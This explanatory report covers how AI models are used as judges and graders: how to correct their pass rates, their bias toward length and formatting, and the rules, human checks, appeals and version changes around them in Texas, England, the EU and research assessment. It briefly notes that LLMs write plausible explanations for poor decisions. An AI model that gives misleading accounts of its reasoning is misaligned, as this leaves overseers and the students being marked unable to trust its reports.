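Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. When Hossain and colleagues treated each vote from a panel of ten judges as a separate observation, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair of answers once. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes and choose a voting method. If the people who label those examples share the judges' bias, this step won't reveal it.

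### Correcting a pass rate

A developer who knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can correct its overall results. Suppose the grader passes 70% of answers. In a checked sample, it passes 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. If t is the true share of good answers, then

0.90t + 0.30(1 − t) = 0.70

t = (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) ≈ 0.67

About 67% of the answers are therefore good. Small errors in the checked sample can matter, because the formula divides by the difference between the grader's pass rates for good and bad answers. If the grader actually passes 35% of bad answers, the true share of good answers is 64%. If a grader passes 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, each one-point error in the overall pass rate moves the estimate by ten points.

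The correction also assumes that the human markers who checked the sample were right. Suppose only half of the answers are good, and the markers accept all of those but also a third of the bad ones because they are long. They then call 67% of the answers good. If the 90% and 30% rates come from their marks, the formula also returns 67%, although the true share is 50%.

The correction would make even a perfect grader's results wrong. Such a grader passes exactly the 50% of answers that are good. It passes 75% of the answers that humans marked good and none that they marked bad, so the formula changes its correct result to 0.50 / 0.75, or 67%, which reintroduces the human error.

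Error rates measured on one system's answers may not apply to another's. Suppose a new chatbot gives the same share of good answers as the old one but writes its bad answers more persuasively, so the grader passes 50% of them instead of 30%. The pass rate rises from 70% to 77%, and a developer who used the old error rates to correct the pass rate would report that the share of good answers had risen from 67% to 78%. Each new system therefore needs its own checked sample.

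The way the developer chose the sample matters too. The *LongDS-Bench* audit was designed to include equal numbers of answers that the judge had passed and failed, so it shows how often each verdict was right. People confirmed 90% of the passes and overturned 4% of the failures. If those rates hold for every model, the top score on the benchmark falls from 48% to about 46%.

An AI judge can reduce the number of human marks developers need, but only to a point. Dorner and colleagues (2025) proved, according to Kohli, that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting its scores with trusted labels cannot cut the number of labels required by more than half.

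### Nine strategies for reducing bias

Developers can also try to make the judge less biased. Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline, and measured success mainly by agreement with human labels. One strategy had the judge reason step by step. Another combined step-by-step reasoning with a rubric, had the judge compare each pair of answers twice in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. The table shows agreement on 400 ordinary pairs of chatbot answers from the benchmark MT-Bench and about 200 adversarial pairs from LLMBar.

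| Judge | Ordinary pairs, plain prompt | Ordinary pairs, combined | Adversarial pairs, plain prompt | Adversarial pairs, combined | Adversarial pairs, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 76.4% |
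| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% | 83.5% |

On ordinary pairs, the combined strategy clearly helped Claude and Gemini Flash, and their gains remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gemini Flash, one of the cheaper judges, reached the highest agreement and cost about a fifteenth as much per verdict as Claude did with the same strategy. No strategy clearly helped GPT-4o or Gemini Pro.

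In each adversarial pair, one answer is clearly better, so a tie always counts as a mistake. The combined strategy made three of the five judges worse on these pairs. Swapping the order alone lowered agreement for all five, by as much as 11 percentage points for GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice for such pairs.

Strategies that raised agreement with people did not always reduce bias. The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with people on ordinary pairs by 11.5 points, but it also slightly raised the model's bias toward markdown, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone raised agreement by only 7.2 points but reduced the markdown bias to 0.49. A developer who chose between the two strategies by agreement would pick the one that left the judge more dependent on formatting. No strategy reduced the preference for length across all the judges, and the training experiments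 suggested that penalties for length can shift a bias elsewhere. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same layout before judging, which removes the formatting cue whether or not human markers respond to it.

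## Rules, human checks and appeals for AI graders

After testing an AI grader, a school or conference still has to decide what the tool should measure, who checks its marks, who can contest them and what happens when the model changes. In Texas, a state agency decides what the scoring engine measures, people rescore part of its work, and school districts can appeal. The organisers of the AAAI conference also chose what their AI reviewer looked for, but they gave it much less power. It gave no scores, so authors had none to contest.

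### Deciding what the tool should measure

Developers of AI review tools often show that a machine can detect a feature and then assume that the feature indicates quality. Hullman wants them to state, at a minimum, what the feature is supposed to reveal and what a reviewer should do about it. She wrote her seven-entry template for research papers, but it also suits essays. Suppose a psychology department wants an LLM to find essays that the first human marker may have misjudged.

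| Entry | For this essay grader |
|---|---|
| Target | How well the essay supports its conclusion with evidence |
| Signal | The LLM's mark out of 100, averaged over five runs |
| Decision | A second person marks the essay if the LLM and the first marker differ by 10 points or more |
| Linking assumption | Large differences usually mean that the first marker made a mistake |
| Failure cases | The LLM undervalues plain prose, or the LLM and the first marker reward the same proxy and so don't differ |
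| Likely misreading | The second marker treats the LLM's mark as the right answer, or staff treat a small difference as proof that a mark is sound |
| Likely adaptation | Students use rarer words and have a chatbot polish their essays |

The linking assumption has a problem when an LLM gives most essays similar marks. In the bioscience study by Kay and colleagues, an LLM would give an essay about 66 or 67, whatever mark a person had given it. With a grader like that, the 10-point rule would typically flag essays marked below about 56 or above about 77, whether or not the first marker was right. The department could avoid this by comparing how the LLM and the marker rank the essays.

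Hullman also wants reviewers to see examples of good work that a tool flags and poor work that it misses. For theoretical proposals, she suggests a stricter standard, a formal model in which the signal improves decisions, like her simulation of replication. She claims only that each standard gives critics something definite to dispute, not that it proves a tool valid or stops people from gaming it. She has not tested whether reviewers make better decisions with such a document.

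Someone also has to decide what the grader should reward. Under House Bill 8, Texas will replace its current school tests by the 2027–2028 school year. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the version the Texas House passed requires the state to involve classroom teachers in setting the grading standards for writing. It also requires advisory committees, or a body independent of the state agency and the test's developer, to judge from evidence whether each test is valid and reliable. That judgement would need to cover the scoring as well as the questions, because a good question helps little if the scoring engine rewards the wrong feature of the answers.

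### Twelve principles for evaluating research

Research evaluators already have rules for using another proxy, the citation count. The Leiden Manifesto (Hicks et al., 2015) sets out ten principles for using it responsibly. *Large language models and responsible research evaluation* (Thelwall, 2026) argues that all ten remain relevant to LLM scores and adds two more.

| Principle | What it means for LLM scores |
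|---|---|
| 1. Use numbers to support expert judgement | Experts decide, because the LLM only guesses quality from patterns in the text |
| 2. Judge work against the institution's mission | Write the prompt for the actual goal, such as benefit to society |
| 3. Protect locally relevant research | Tell the model to value it |
| 4. Keep methods open and simple | Declare the model, its version, the prompts and how the evaluators combined the scores |
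| 5. Let those evaluated verify the results | Publish enough detail for them to reproduce their scores |
| 6. Allow for differences between fields | Adjust for fields in which the model gives higher average scores |
| 7. Judge individuals on their whole portfolio | Leave this to people, perhaps with an LLM's help in sorting many applicants |
| 8. Avoid false precision | Say that another model or prompt could give a very different score |
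| 9. Consider effects on the research system | Expect some authors to write for the model |
| 10. Review the indicators regularly | Keep testing as new models appear |
| 11. Weigh costs against benefits (new) | Use a cheaper method if the decision doesn't justify the best one |
| 12. Comply with copyright law (new) | Check that the law and the publisher allow an LLM to process the text |

The cost principle can conflict with the preference for experts. The REF cost £471 million, including £24 million for expert review. Thelwall considers the total reasonable because the exercise directed £15 billion of funding, but it came to about £7,000 per researcher, which a small country or a single department could rarely justify.

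Copyright can rule out an otherwise good method. Some publishers prohibit processing their articles with AI. UK copyright law allows text mining for non-commercial research, but evaluating staff may not count as research.

Thelwall separates accuracy from bias. The most accurate method overall may still be unacceptable if it consistently underrates one group, such as applied researchers. An evaluator who reports only overall agreement with experts would miss this bias.

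LLMs can only partly satisfy the transparency principle. Evaluators can publish the prompt and, for some models, all the parameters, but nobody can trace through billions of parameters to see why a paper got its score. LLMs write plausible explanations even for poor decisions, so asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this. Human experts can't fully explain their judgements either, whereas anyone can recalculate a simple citation indicator.

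Letting researchers verify a score may also help them manipulate it. Thelwall recommends that evaluators publish the exact model, prompt, settings and random seed. With those, an author could keep rewriting an abstract until its score rose. He doubts that this would work well, since models differ and change, and journal reviewers may reject exaggerated claims. But in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, an LLM's rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores without any new research, which suggests that it can work. Evaluators could withhold the prompt until after the deadline, though they would then need a new one for the next round.

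### Rules that require a person

England does not allow an AI system to be the sole marker of a qualification. Ofqual (2026), the exams regulator, considers AI promising for training markers and checking their work but far from ready for high-stakes marking. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who uses criteria to judge what a learner has achieved. The ban also covers marking by schools and colleges.

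That definition sets no minimum for how much work the person must do. A teacher who reads an essay before looking at the machine's mark clearly makes a judgement, but one who approves 60 machine marks in ten minutes may not.

Ofqual has since updated its approach to AI. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* welcomes the change and argues that the question is now how to build the evidence and governance to use AI responsibly in assessment, not whether it has a place there. Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications* reports that Ofqual also advises exam boards to treat the results of cheating-detection tools as evidence and not as the sole basis for a decision, because such tools can miss cheating and accuse honest students.

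The EU AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. The main duties for high-risk systems include risk management throughout the system's life, transparency, and effective human oversight (Dussert, 2026, *Who judges the judges?*). These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. For uses such as marking essays, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In June, the European Commission was still consulting on guidelines for classifying high-risk systems, and Dussert expects that these could narrow or widen the set of systems with such duties.

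Research conferences and national assessments have struggled to control what reviewers do in private. ICLR let authors and reviewers use AI in 2026. In *Can national research assessment systems survive the AI storm?*, Rushforth, Wouters and Waltman report that AI alone wrote 21% of ICLR's 76,000 reviews that year. A ban does not guarantee compliance, since ICML caught reviewers using LLMs after they had agreed not to.

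Rushforth and colleagues predict a similar future for exercises such as the REF. Organisers would formally ban AI tools, because admitting their use could lead to lawsuits over decisions that nobody can explain, but would be unable to verify that reviewers comply. The researchers consider the Dutch national system less exposed to this problem, partly because its panels meet the departments they evaluate and its results do not directly determine funding. That gives departments and panels more room to discuss their use of AI openly.

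### Keeping human checks independent

People often rely too much on the information a machine gives them. Hullman cites several studies of this and says the risk is greatest when people lack the time, expertise or incentive to check. She also asks why an ordinary reviewer should know how to use a flag if its developers can't explain what it means. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, students submitted nearly all the machine-drafted reports unchanged, which suggests that requiring a person to sign off on a machine's work may add little.

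Flags can influence a review even if the reviewer rejects many of them. A reviewer who spends an hour on ten machine-generated objections has less time to look for problems the machine missed. Authors must also answer a longer list of objections, and Hullman points out that this may leave them less time for reviewing other papers.

Jisc, which provides digital services to UK education, ran a year-long pilot of AI marking tools at 38 colleges and universities. According to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*, participants found it hard in practice to keep a human in the loop. Parallel marking, in which a teacher and the tool mark the same work, helped. If the teacher marks first, the machine's mark can't influence the teacher's. But parallel marking saves little time on the essays it covers, so a college that wanted to reduce its workload could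 use it only on a sample of essays.

Participants also found that the tools gave more accurate and consistent results when teachers wrote down their expectations clearly. They judged feedback on work in progress to be the least risky use, because a student can ignore a bad comment more easily than a bad grade. These findings are provisional, because the companies behind the tools took part in the pilot and FE News gives no figures for accuracy, time saved or how often teachers changed the tools' marks.

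An organisation that can't check every mark has to choose which ones people will check. Checking the marks in which the machine has low confidence corrects more errors, but checking a random sample reveals errors that the machine makes with high confidence. Suppose a machine marks 10,000 essays and reports low confidence in 1,600. Suppose also that it is wrong on 30% of those and 5% of the rest, and that the human checkers are always right.

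| What people check | Essays checked | Expected errors corrected | Estimated error rate among confident marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low-confidence essays | 1,600 | 480 | None |
| A random sample of all essays | 1,600 | 144 | 5%, give or take 1.2 points |
| All low-confidence essays and 500 random others | 2,100 | 505 | 5%, give or take 1.9 points |

With the first method, 420 errors remain undetected. The 500 extra checks in the last row correct only 25 errors, but they give the organisation a reasonable estimate of how many are left. These checks matter for proxies because an engine that has learned to reward length may grade a long, empty essay with very high confidence.

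Texas has people check randomly chosen answers as well as unusual ones. The unusual ones include answers with slang or another language, according to the Houston Chronicle (2024). But random checks work only if the checkers don't share the engine's bias. If the checkers also reward length, they will confirm the engine's mistakes.

### Using disagreement between judges

Another way to choose cases for human review is to have several LLMs judge the same work and send a person the cases on which they disagree. Dussert builds this into GOVLLM, an open-source program that monitors whether chatbots comply with regulations. Each judge scores an answer on several criteria, such as data protection and accessibility, and the program combines the scores using weights set by the operator. If the judges' scores differ by more than a set amount, the program refers the answer to a person. Averaging the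 scores would hide this disagreement, which may mean that the rule itself is unclear.

Dussert leaves this mechanism for later testing, but she did test four small models on 49 examples. They matched the reference verdicts in 51.5% to 69.1% of cases. Changing the order of the questions lowered one judge's agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Some disagreements between such judges will therefore come from weaknesses in the models, and people would spend time on cases that are actually clear.

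A rule that sends only disputed items to a person misses any error the judges all share. Kohli's nine judges unanimously gave the wrong answer on 29 of 1,000 items, so this rule would require 681 human decisions and still let those 29 errors through.

OpRaise's three models all chose the same degree class for 56% of the British psychology essays, but their combined mark matched the official class for only 44%. If the combined mark fell in the shared class whenever the models agreed, then on at least 12% of the essays all three models agreed with each other but not with the human marker. The human mark may be wrong in some of those cases, but a rule that flags essays only when the models disagree would miss all of them, so it is useful only alongside random checks.

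### Who appeals in Texas

Checks before release can't catch everything, so people also need a way to contest a result. In Texas, a district requests a rescore through an online system and must include a purchase order number, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. Unsuccessful requests cost $50, and an official quoted in San Antonio Report suggested that the fee exists to stop districts from sending back every test.

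The cost of a successful appeal therefore depends on how well a district chooses which tests to submit. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests in 2026, and 34% came back with higher scores, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). At $50 for each test that did not, Dallas would owe about $168,000, or $97 for every score that rose. The Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City district told KSAT that scores changed on 133 of the 452 tests it submitted in grades 3 to 8, but on only 11 of its 145 high-school English tests. Each raised score would have cost the district about $120 in the lower grades and $609 in high school.

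The state estimates that scoring all the essays by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, or roughly $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million pupils who took the reading tests. One failed appeal therefore costs a district as much as hand-scoring would add for eight to ten pupils. Many districts already run deficits, according to the Texas teachers' association ATPE in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*. A bill in the Texas Legislature proposed a free human rescore for any pupil who failed a machine-graded test, if a parent asked in writing.

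More than 250 Texas districts and charter networks, about a fifth of the state's total, requested rescores in 2026. Nearly 90% of them had at least one reading score raised. The director of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributes the increase in requests to growing awareness among superintendents. A pupil's chance of a rescore depends partly on whether local officials know about the process and have time to read essays.

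Better access to the essays may also have contributed, since a school has to be able to compare a mark with the answer before contesting it. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas Assessment Program Updates for the 2025–2026 School Year* (2025) announced that districts could download written answers for a whole class, campus or district from spring 2026.

Districts have their own reasons to appeal, because test results feed into public ratings of schools and years of failing ratings can lead to a state takeover. Dallas officials estimate that automatic and requested rescores together improved the ratings of five schools. A district may therefore pay to rescore tests that could change a school's rating, and these may not be the tests with the worst marking errors.

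For pupils, timing matters as much as cost. News-Journal reports that results arrive weeks after the school year ends. At one Dallas high school in 2025, 22 of 59 rescored tests received higher scores, and seven pupils went from failing to passing. Some of them no longer needed remedial English, but they had believed they had failed until the new scores arrived.

### Automatic rescoring and scores that can only rise

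Texas now has people rescore the essays of pupils who are one point short of the next performance level, without waiting for a request. House Bill 8 requires this from the 2027–2028 school year, but the state began in December 2025, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. In Northside, a San Antonio district, automatic rescoring affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8.

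This is fairer than relying on appeals, because a pupil's chance of a second opinion no longer depends on the district's money or knowledge. The Texas Education Agency (2026) also gave districts a report comparing original and updated scores for the first tests it rescored this way. If the state published such comparisons for all districts, they would be better evidence about the engine than appeals, since the districts did not choose which tests to rescore.

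Scores can't fall on appeal, so pupils risk nothing by asking for a rescore. But rescoring only pupils who just missed a level, and only ever raising their scores, also increases undeserved passes. Suppose the pass mark is 6 and each marker gives an essay the mark it deserves half the time, one point too few a quarter of the time, and one point too many the remaining quarter. The table shows what happens to pupils whose work deserves exactly 6 or exactly 5.

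| Rescoring rule | Pupils who deserve 6 but fail | Pupils who deserve 5 but pass |
|---|---|---|
| No rescoring | 25% | 25% |
| Rescore marks of 5, which can only rise | 6% | 38% |
| Rescore marks of 5 and 6, and use the second mark | 19% | 19% |

The second rule protects pupils who deserve to pass, and a state could reasonably prefer it if an undeserved fail means a year of remedial classes. It is harder to defend for school ratings, because schools whose districts appeal more will gain more of these lucky increases even if their pupils write no better. Texas could count the higher mark for the pupil and the average of the two marks for the school.

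An appeals system with this rule can't reveal when a grader is too generous, because nobody has a reason to contest a high mark. The state therefore also needs its own checks. Its annual review, which didn't require an appeal, corrected scores for very short answers and raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts, according to The Texas Tribune. However, the review didn't lower any scores.

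### When the grader changes

A software update can change every mark an AI grader gives at once, whereas a human marker's habits usually change gradually. Thelwall gives the example of an author who has 20 excellent papers according to one LLM and only five according to the next year's version. He thinks this matters little for the REF, which scores each paper once, but a researcher who applies for jobs two years in a row could find the same papers rated much lower the second time.

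Dussert proposes a cycle for managing such changes, in which developers test a model, a person approves it for use, and the program monitors its answers and withdraws it if its behaviour gets worse. She argues that even an unchanged model needs monitoring, because people may start to use it in ways the original test did not cover. In essay marking, pupils could learn what a grader rewards and write essays unlike those in its test sample.

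An approval test should check more than agreement with human marks, because an update could raise that agreement slightly while doubling the extra marks the engine gives long essays. An exam board could detect this by running the old and new versions on the same essays, including pairs that differ only in length or style, and comparing the changes in score. Thelwall suggests that research evaluators could similarly test each new model on a fixed set of articles with expert scores, though he expects the set to be difficult to create.

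Appeals also require a record of what produced the original mark. The developers of the Texas engine refit it to new answers during each test, although state officials have stressed, according to KSAT, that it does not learn from one answer to the next. A useful record would include the engine or model version, the prompt, the settings and the software that sent the text, because Popov found that the same model scored the same exam answer differently through two interfaces.

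If a university uses a commercial model and the provider withdraws it, nobody can rerun the model to check a contested mark exactly. With an open-weight model, the university can keep its own copy. Rerunning the old version shows whether the system worked as intended, but a student who believes it rewards the wrong things still needs a person to mark the essay without seeing the machine's score.
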